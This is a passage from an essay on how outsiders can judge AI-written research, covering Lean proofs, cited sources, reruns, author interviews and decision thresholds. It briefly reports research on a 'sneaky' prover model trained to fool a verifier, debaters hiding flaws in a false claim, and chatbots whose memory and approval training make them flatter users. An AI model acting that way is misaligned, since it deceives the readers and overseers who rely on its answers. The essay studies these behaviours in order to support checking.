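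Checking the translation into Lean should take far less work than refereeing the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that OpenAI listed twelve formal statements for its August results, so a reader can check those statements and the definitions they use instead of reading 249 pages.

### What an outsider gains

One of the October manuscripts is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that the function never equals zero at a point whose real part is above 7/8. An outsider can't follow the argument. But the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so the outsider can ask anyone who knows Lean and some number theory whether it matches the claim. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the proof, and Leech and colleagues link to an independent check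 of it.

Another manuscript, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long and depends on two other new manuscripts from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A reader who has only the text needs specialists, possibly from different fields, to check the key steps in all three papers.

The advantage was even clearer in November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to read, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof.

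The community had four reasons to trust the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

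An outsider can therefore be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true before anyone has explained why. The Lean community was still looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas. A formal proof establishes correctness, but a reader still needs a specialist to learn whether the method is new or what else it could do.

The outsider also relies on other people's equipment. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile the proof's 13 million lines, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

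Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most papers, but Quanta Magazine describes how quickly this changed. In May 2026 Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks automatically was full of errors. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and two months later they could do it in 30 hours. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

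As formalising proofs gets easier, a missing formal proof will become more informative. If nearly every author of a correct proof could formalise it overnight, a reader could reasonably ask why one hadn't. Authors can't yet do this in fields whose basic definitions are missing from Mathlib. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among the most experienced people in the field, also warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage.

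### Links to exact passages

Most papers contain claims that Lean can't express. An author can still link each factual claim to the passage that supports it, so a reader can compare two sentences instead of searching a book. Comparing them takes no training if the claim appears in the passage in plain words.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained a model to attach a word-for-word quotation to each answer. Human raters found 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. But a quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

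Ordinary AI search engines did worse when Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four of them for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Human checkers found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Today's systems are probably better, but someone still has to open the cited source to confirm that it supports the sentence.

Readers don't always follow links to sources, and a link they don't open is only a surface sign of reliability. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even if the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

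Sources can still help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on its wrong answers. Most aids do less to help people separate good answers from bad ones.

Explanations can also mislead people who are checking facts. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims using either search results or a language model's explanations. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* reports that people who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people both worked no better than giving them search results alone. Someone in a hurry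 will tend to read the explanation, so a non-expert who has both should probably start with the search results.

These participants checked short factual claims, but in a technical paper the linked passage may be a theorem whose conditions the reader can't interpret. If an outsider had followed a link from ChatGPT's failed solution to First Proof's fifth problem, they would have found a real theorem on the right subject, but they would still have had to notice the word "almost" to catch the error.

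### Code that someone else can run

When an author publishes code and data, readers can rerun the calculation and check whether it produces the numbers in the paper. A successful rerun does not reveal faults such as invented measurements, which need other kinds of checking.

Rerunning a paper's code takes some computer skill, and it often fails for mundane technical reasons. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 9,000 files of statistical code that researchers had deposited with their data, and 74% stopped with an error. After an automatic clean-up, which fixed problems such as file locations that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still did. A crash is therefore weak evidence that a paper is wrong. Authors can avoid most of these problems by packaging the code with the exact software it needs, and an AI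 agent can now do much of the repair work for an outsider.

A 2010 economics paper contained the kind of fault a non-expert can find this way. In it, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by 0.1% a year on average when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce this from public data, so he asked them for their spreadsheet. Anyone who uses spreadsheets could have seen that one formula for an average left out five countries because its range of cells ended too early.

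When Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin redid the analysis in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), they got average growth of 2.2%. The formula accounted for only about 0.3 points of the difference from Reinhart and Rogoff's figure. Most of it came from their leaving out some years of data and from how they weighted countries, which gave a single bad year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 years in Britain. An outsider with the spreadsheet could discover that the weighting mattered a great deal, but deciding which weighting is right takes an economist, and economists still disagree about it.

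Rerunning the code with one choice changed is therefore more useful than just running it, because an outsider with no opinion about the correct choice can still find out whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Training a model to be checkable

Authors add these aids to a finished argument, but developers can also train a model to write arguments that a weaker reader can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

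The researchers used school-level mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions and earned a reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the process for several rounds. The verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weak reader could recognize as correct.

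As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but were also fooled more often by the sneaky prover's. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check.

Training the helpful prover to write checkable solutions improved its accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It may be acceptable if someone has to rely on the answer and can't afford an expert, but a developer competing on benchmark scores has little reason to accept it. The method also needs problems with known answers, so that the verifier can learn which solutions are wrong.

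Another approach replaces the small verifier, which can make mistakes, with a simple program. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a model to find the largest number that divides two others and to output extra numbers, like the 7 and the 3 in the example of 1,071 and 462. The program then checks the equations. The model can still fail to give a proof, but the program never accepts a wrong answer.

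*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with arguments that no such program can check. In a debate, a dishonest side can split a false claim into so many parts that its opponent can't find the faulty one. In the paper's version, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The paper proves that the honest side can win under certain conditions, but the result is theoretical, and it requires that the answer not depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

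In mathematics, automatic formalisation may make the legibility tax easier to avoid. One model can search for a proof in whatever way works best, even if the search is hard to follow, and another can then translate the result into Lean.

### Fields without such a check

Formalising a philosophical argument rarely settles the disagreement about it. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo put Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God into computer-checkable form. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), they report that a program found a contradiction in Gödel's original premises, which philosophers had missed for decades. A slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott is consistent, and its conclusion follows from its premises, but a computer check can't establish whether those premises are true.

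A history paper might link to a letter to show that a minister complained about tariffs in 1923, then conclude that tariffs brought down the government. The letter may be genuine and the quotation exact, but the paper may not mention a hundred other letters with complaints about something else. An outsider can't see what the author left out, and a historian would have to know the archive to notice.

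Papers on policy and strategy often recommend one course of action over another. A reader can rerun a model of a new tax's effects, but the result may depend on a guess about how companies will respond. Waiting for the outcome doesn't always settle the question either. People in Santa Fe can check whether Goldman's eclipse is visible there, but if a government adopts the tax and emissions fall, nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. If no war follows a strategy for preventing one, the strategy may have worked or there may have been no danger.

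## Judging the source instead of the text, and deciding when to rely on it

Some papers give an outsider nothing to compile, rerun or add up. The outsider can still ask who or what stands behind the paper. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two people who claim expertise disagree:

- the arguments they give and how they answer each other
- whether other experts agree with them
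- credentials and other ratings from people qualified to judge
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He was writing in 2001 about human experts. If an AI wrote the paper, some of this evidence is much less useful, while track records may be more useful.

### What an argument or an endorsement adds

Goldman doubted that novices could judge a technical argument on its merits, but thought they could learn something from how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

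An outsider who forwards a specialist's objection to the AI that wrote the paper may quickly get a fluent rebuttal or an equally fluent apology, depending partly on how they phrase the request. Neither reply is much evidence of who is right unless it includes something the outsider can check, like the three coins of equal weight.

An endorsement from another expert can add a lot or nothing. Write X for "the first expert endorses the claim" and Y for "the second expert endorses it". The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is

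P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)

If the second expert endorses whatever the first one does, both probabilities in the second fraction are one, so the second endorsement adds nothing. Goldman showed that the same is true if the second expert follows the first only 40% or 80% of the time, but is equally likely to follow whether the first is right or wrong. The second endorsement counts only if it is more likely when the first expert is right. That can happen if the second expert ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none.

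Suppose a mathematician approves 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. Her approval raises an outsider's belief in a proof from 50% to 90%. If a second mathematician with the same record checks the proof independently and also approves it, the belief rises to about 99%. If instead a thousand people share the first verdict online without reading the proof, the belief stays at 90%. An outsider who sees a much-discussed AI paper should therefore count only the people who have worked through it. Agreement among AI checkers with a shared blind spot is also weak evidence, because their verdicts are not independent.

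### Credentials after AI

A degree shows that a university was satisfied with someone's command of a field's methods. When people wrote their own papers, a doctorate in the right subject also suggested that the author understood the paper, but it no longer does. Gans, a professor of economics, had an econometrics paper that he could not follow. A specialist's name on an AI-written paper shows that someone was able to check it, but an outsider still has to ask whether they did.

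A missing credential is weaker evidence too. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* describes Brandon Yates, who writes music for an animated series and taught himself general relativity. He built a computer algebra program to study what happens when two spacetimes meet at a thin shell, found a result he thought was new, and sent it to a physics journal. The reviewers asked only for small changes to the presentation. The day after the paper came out in June 2026, a physicist told the journal that Yates seemed to have no scientific education and had probably used AI to generate the manuscript.

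Yates said AI had helped him with phrasing, formatting and a script that verified the mathematics. The journal's co-executive editor called his background "clearly suspicious" but found no evidence of improper use of AI. Eric Poisson, the physicist whose lectures had inspired the work, described the paper as a straightforward exercise with no particular novelty and said he saw "nothing objectionable about it".

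The complaint, as Retraction Watch reports it, did not identify a mistake in the paper. Poisson's comment was brief and may not have been based on a full check, but it is better evidence about the paper than anything in Yates's biography. Credentials are useful for deciding which papers to check first, but they add little once a specialist has read the paper.

### Who gains if the claim is believed

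A source's interests are often the easiest kind of evidence for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose half of 100 company-sponsored studies test drugs that deserve an unfavourable conclusion, but only five studies reach one. Of the 95 drugs that avoid an unfavourable conclusion, at most 50 deserve to. A reader who learns that a company's study was not unfavourable should therefore raise their belief that the drug deserved that result from 50% to at most 53%. By the same reasoning, such a result from a nonprofit's study could raise it to as much as 81%. Companies may sponsor trials of more promising drugs, in which case the comparison exaggerates the bias.

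AI companies gain when people believe their models make discoveries. A physicist turned science journalist describes an example in a blog series that includes *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*. He had written that he would take AI seriously when it solved one of the big outstanding problems in his old field, the study of how particles scatter. Anthropic's staff read this, solved one with Claude, and paid him to write about it.

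He tells readers that he signed nothing, kept control of the message and charged about what he would have earned from journalism. He also admits that he never saw the model's logs. His best reason for believing the company is that it used a publicly available model, so other scientists would soon try similar problems and expose any exaggeration. An outsider can give weight to that reason without knowing how honest he is.

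A chatbot has no money at stake, but training that rewards approval can bias it towards pleasing the user, and so can its memory of earlier conversations. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with and without such a memory. When the models remembered a user who had wanted emotional support, they judged mathematical work, arguments and poems too kindly. When they remembered a user who had described being harmed by uncritical feedback, they were too harsh. It is therefore better to switch memory off before asking an AI to judge a paper.

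### Track records

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best source of evidence. A novice can't assess a mechanic's diagnosis but can see whether the car runs afterwards. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, the novice also has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

Judging the source works better for AI systems than for most human experts. Researchers can give many AI systems the same problems and publish the scores, as First Proof does, but few human specialists have a published error rate.

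But the track record has to come from the same system that wrote the paper, doing the same kind of work. ProofCouncil is built mainly on GPT-6 Astra but solved more of First Proof's problems than the model did alone, so a score for one doesn't apply to the other. Neither score applies to last year's model or to a physics experiment.

The number of attempts made before the published one also matters. Someone at Anthropic tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude, and an early attempt failed. *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You* reports that about 600 tries failed, but one proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts. The best earlier figure was 41.6%.

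Someone who heard only about the success would overrate the model, and someone who heard only about the 600 failures might wrongly dismiss the new result. The useful track record is the one for results that were selected and checked in the same way. The label "Written with AI" doesn't provide this information, but an outsider can ask the author which system they used, how many attempts they made and how they chose this one.

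### Fields where only insiders can recognise an expert

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that novices can't use track records in some fields. He calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that outsiders can judge. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. In "subtle" fields, only experts can tell good results from bad. Nguyen's examples include number theory, where a good proof looks to him "indistinguishable from mechanically generated garbage".

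Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle field through its connection to an obvious one. They can't assess particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physics. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such connection a cognitive island. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples, and he suspects that philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics may be similar.

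Elijah Millgram, another philosopher, thinks the problem is much more widespread. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen summarises him as arguing that each specialised field has its own jargon and way of reasoning, which people in other fields cannot understand. A university dean, for instance, can't tell whether a job candidate is any good without asking the department.

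Formal proof has made number theory easier for outsiders to judge, because they can see whether independent checkers accept a proof. They have no such test for AI-written philosophy.

Islands are dangerous because people choose their experts using the same beliefs that need correcting. Someone with a mistaken moral outlook will probably pick an adviser who shares it and will make it worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Chatbots make this easier to fall into, because a person with a faulty theory can consult several models and keep working with the one whose praise seems most intelligent to them.

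Nguyen argues that advice can still be useful on an island, because people who already have some skill in the field can recognise better advisers and learn from them. This helps a specialist who wants a second opinion, but it offers little to a complete outsider.

Other critics doubt the experts themselves. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not much more likely to be true than a novice's, or even than chance. Evidence from AI-written work supports this for some questions but not others. Researchers scoring proposals for AI safety research often disagreed before they discussed them, but the First Proof referees nearly always agreed on whether a solution passed, and could often point to the step that failed. Outsiders therefore have more reason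 to trust specialists when they are checking an argument than when they are predicting which idea will turn out well.

A novice is harder to help when every available expert may have something to gain, and Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, thinks this may be the usual situation. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that trying to settle conflicts between experts won't reliably move people from doubt to a better-justified judgement. Even if that is right, an outsider who can't decide which of two experts to believe may still have to decide what to do, and can sometimes do so without relying on either.

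### From a familiar field to an unfamiliar one

Many people judge an AI by asking it about something they know well. The argument behind this runs as follows:

1. The AI was right in the field where I could check it.
2. The new field is similar in the ways that affect whether the AI is right.
3. So the AI is probably right in the new field too.

The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described a newspaper reader who knows a subject and sees that an article about it is full of errors, some so bad that the article reverses cause and effect. The reader then turns to the foreign news and trusts it as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

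Crichton thought that errors in an article on a subject the reader knows should make the reader distrust the other articles. That inference depends on the fields being similar. Different journalists write about physics and foreign affairs, so the physics reporter's mistakes are only weak evidence about the foreign correspondent's reliability. Crichton offered no measurements, and he had told his audience that he would speak without factual support.

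Someone who trusts an AI on other subjects because it was right about their own is using what they learned, but may be wrong to assume that it is equally reliable on both. Checking more answers in their own subject won't test that assumption. If a reader starts with no idea how reliable an AI is and then finds that all n answers they check are right, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next answer in that subject is right at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92% after ten answers and 99% after a hundred.

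Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is equally reliable in the new field, and that otherwise it is right only 40% of the time. After ten correct answers in the old field, the chance that its answer in the new field is right is

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 40% = 66%

After a hundred correct answers, it is 70%. Ninety more checks add only four percentage points, because most of the doubt is about how similar the fields are.

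Results from current models give good reason for that doubt. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the First Proof problems, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance at picking the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers preferred. These results show that a mathematician who was impressed by the model's proofs would have had no basis for trusting its judgment of research plans. They can't be used to rank fields, because the tests measure different things.

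Reliability can also vary within a single paper. In Schwartz's physics project, Claude was quick at standard checks but had started from the wrong formula. A reader who tested Claude on routine calculations would have learned little about whether it had started from the right one.

Similarity in the type of task may therefore matter more than similarity in subject. The scattering problem that Anthropic solved had a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You* reports that the solution cost roughly $1,000 and that another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. The former physicist expects AI to do well on problems that someone with expertise in another field, or better programming skills, could solve. He doesn't expect the same of quantum gravity, where he thinks the difficulty is choosing which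 unwelcome consequences to accept. By this standard, a long calculation in physics has more in common with a long calculation in engineering than with a dispute about the foundations of physics.

It also suggests how much AI can help people do work outside their own occupation. Price and Yates both got results in fields where they had no advanced training. Both had well-defined problems and results that specialists could assess. Such successes are reported individually, so they don't show how often people who try this fail. They also show only that an outsider can produce sound work with an AI's help, which is easier than knowing that the work is sound.

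### Someone who answers for the paper

An outsider can also look for someone who understands the paper and takes responsibility for its claims. Authors traditionally vouched for a paper in this way by putting their names on it. In August 2026, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tested whether some authors could still vouch for their papers.

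机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that Shah informally picked ten submissions already due for desk rejection, meaning rejection without outside review. He wrote to the authors that an editor would like to talk to them to understand the paper better. One team withdrew its paper, another author was too busy to talk, and a third arranged a meeting but didn't turn up. Shah met authors from the other seven papers, including undergraduates, doctoral students, university teachers and independent researchers.

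He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and harder ones about particular formulas and design choices.

| How the authors did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

The three papers in the last row each had a single author. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers. The third could not find where the paper supported several key results from its abstract. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which an AI-text detector rated as entirely AI-generated. Another author, while explaining an analysis, unintentionally described p-hacking, the practice of changing an analysis until the result looks statistically significant.

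Shah read the paper by the author who had answered everything and found a major error in one of its main conclusions, which the author acknowledged. TMLR rejected all ten papers and invited only this author to correct the error or narrow the claim and resubmit.

The journal's editors had already marked all ten papers for rejection without review, so the trial can't show how many of TMLR's authors understand their papers or how well such questions separate sound papers from unsound ones. It does show that an author can understand a paper that is wrong, and Price's case shows that someone can submit a correct proof without being able to explain it.

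Even so, an author who understands the paper is useful to an outsider. If a reader or a second AI raises an objection, that author can answer it or, like the one in Shah's trial, admit the mistake. An outsider can ask any author a version of Shah's simplest question, which is where the paper supports a particular claim in the abstract. It is best to ask in conversation, since a written reply may come from the AI. The outsider may not be able to tell whether the answer is right, but will notice if the author can't find the supporting passage.

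Shah and three colleagues have since proposed a more systematic test called greCAPTCHA. A program writes questions about a paper, and the author answers them under supervision. The questions cover, for instance, why the authors made a choice that the paper doesn't explain, or when the method would fail. In a trial, 31 researchers each answered questions about one of their own papers and one they had never seen. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions hardly helped to tell authors from non-authors, because people could find the answers by searching the PDF.

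One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper to him before the test. He scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own paper. This is only one person, but it suggests that a chatbot's explanation may not prepare someone to judge a paper. The test isn't ready to be used for career decisions. According to 机器之心, its lowest error rate was about 20%, so it might wrongly fail one genuine author in five. Participants also pointed out that a co-author may have done the part in question, and that the test may favour people who type fast or write English easily.

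### Finding an independent specialist

When science journalists can't assess a claim, their rule is to ask an expert who had no part in the work. According to *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, editors won't publish the article if the journalist can't find an independent expert who will speak well of the result.

The right expert usually has a very narrow specialism. A physicist, or even a particle physicist, may be no help, because researchers concentrate on particular methods and goals. The former physicist says he could no longer verify a paper on the topics he used to research. Researchers who use the same method or work on the same problem can verify a new paper, and an outsider can find their names on the papers it cites at its key steps. The former physicist also considers it a bad sign when amateurs send him their discoveries, because people who had read the literature would know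 whom to ask.

Specialists' time is scarce, however. Reiter (2026) writes in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that a journal editor may give a paper 10 to 15 minutes and reject it if they still don't understand it. He thinks many LLM-written papers, perhaps most, fail this test. At TMLR, the share of submissions rejected without outside review rose from about 6% in 2023 to about 53%. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers in his experiment, even with an AI helping him understand them.

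An outsider who sends forty pages to a specialist they don't know and asks whether they are right will probably get no answer, but a question about one step has a better chance. For ChatGPT's failed solution to First Proof's fifth problem, the outsider might have asked, "Does this theorem hold for every starting shape, or only for almost every one?" A specialist could answer that in a minute, although an outsider would often need an AI checker's help to find the step to ask about.

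People who believe they have made a discovery with an AI can do some of the work before they approach anyone. A sensible checklist has three steps:

1. **Get a fresh verdict.** Give the work to a different model, with memory off, and present it as someone else's. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and don't take a critical answer back to the first AI to have it explained away.
2. **Try to prove the idea wrong.** State a specific prediction that existing theories don't make, design an experiment that would fail if the idea were false, and record the prediction publicly before running it.
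3. **Write a short version.** Explain the claim and the tests it has passed as briefly and simply as possible, then ask a specialist politely for comments.

The fresh verdict is still only an AI's opinion, and may be too favourable. The experiment is a stronger test but doesn't suit every subject. A mathematician would try to formalise the proof instead, and some good science explains existing observations without predicting new ones. Someone whose idea fails the first two steps has saved a specialist's time and perhaps avoided embarrassment.

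### When to rely on a claim

After all this, an outsider may have only a rough estimate of how likely a claim is to be right. Whether that is enough depends on what happens if the claim is wrong.

Let p be the probability that the claim is right, B the benefit of relying on it if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Not relying on it brings neither. On average, relying on the claim gains pB and loses (1 − p)L, so it is worthwhile if

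pB > (1 − p)L

which is the same as

p > L / (B + L)

Suppose an AI-written paper describes a faster way to sort a large spreadsheet. The reader saves an hour if it works and wastes an hour if it doesn't. The loss L equals the benefit B, so the reader should try the method if they think it is more likely to work than not.

Suppose a paper claims that a cheaper sealant lasts as long as the one a builder already uses. Switching would save the builder $1,000 (B) if the claim is right and cost $9,000 in repairs (L) if it is wrong. Because L is nine times B, the builder should switch only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be right.

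A track record can supply a starting value for p. If 70% of similar papers from the same system are right, that is enough for the spreadsheet but not for the sealant. A clean report from an AI checker might raise p enough for the sealant too. The two invented checkers from the earlier example both object to 20% of sound papers. The weak one finds a serious fault in 30% of unsound papers, so a clean report from it raises p from 70% to only 73%. The strong one finds a serious fault in 90% of unsound papers, so a clean report from it raises p from 70% to 95%, enough for the builder to switch. This assumes that the checker is that good on papers of this kind, which an outsider may not know.

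The builder could also pay a materials scientist to check the claim. If the scientist were always right, the builder would switch only when the claim was right. The check would then be worth pB or (1 − p)L, whichever is smaller, because it would let a builder who would otherwise not switch gain the benefit when the claim is right, and would save one who would otherwise switch from the loss when it is wrong.

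Real specialists make mistakes. The last column of the table is for one who approves 95% of correct claims and 20% of incorrect ones.

| Chance the claim is right | Best choice without a check | Most to pay for a perfect check | Most to pay for a fallible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Don't switch | $500 | $0 |
| 80% | Don't switch | $800 | $400 |
| 90% | Either | $900 | $675 |
| 95% | Switch | $450 | $313 |
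| 99% | Switch | $90 | $23 |

A check is worth most when the builder is undecided about switching sealants, because it is most likely to prevent a mistake then. If the builder is only 50% confident in the claim, the fallible check is worth nothing, because even the specialist's approval would raise that confidence to only 83%, below the 90% needed to give up the old sealant. For the spreadsheet, even a perfect check is worth at most half an hour of the reader's time.

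If the builder keeps the $1,000 and the homeowner pays for the repairs, a builder who counted only their own costs would switch at almost any probability, so L should include the homeowner's $9,000.

Nobody will know p exactly, but a rough range is often enough. A reader who can say only that a claim is 60% to 85% likely to be right can go ahead with the spreadsheet, but the builder, given the same range, should keep the old sealant or pay for a check.
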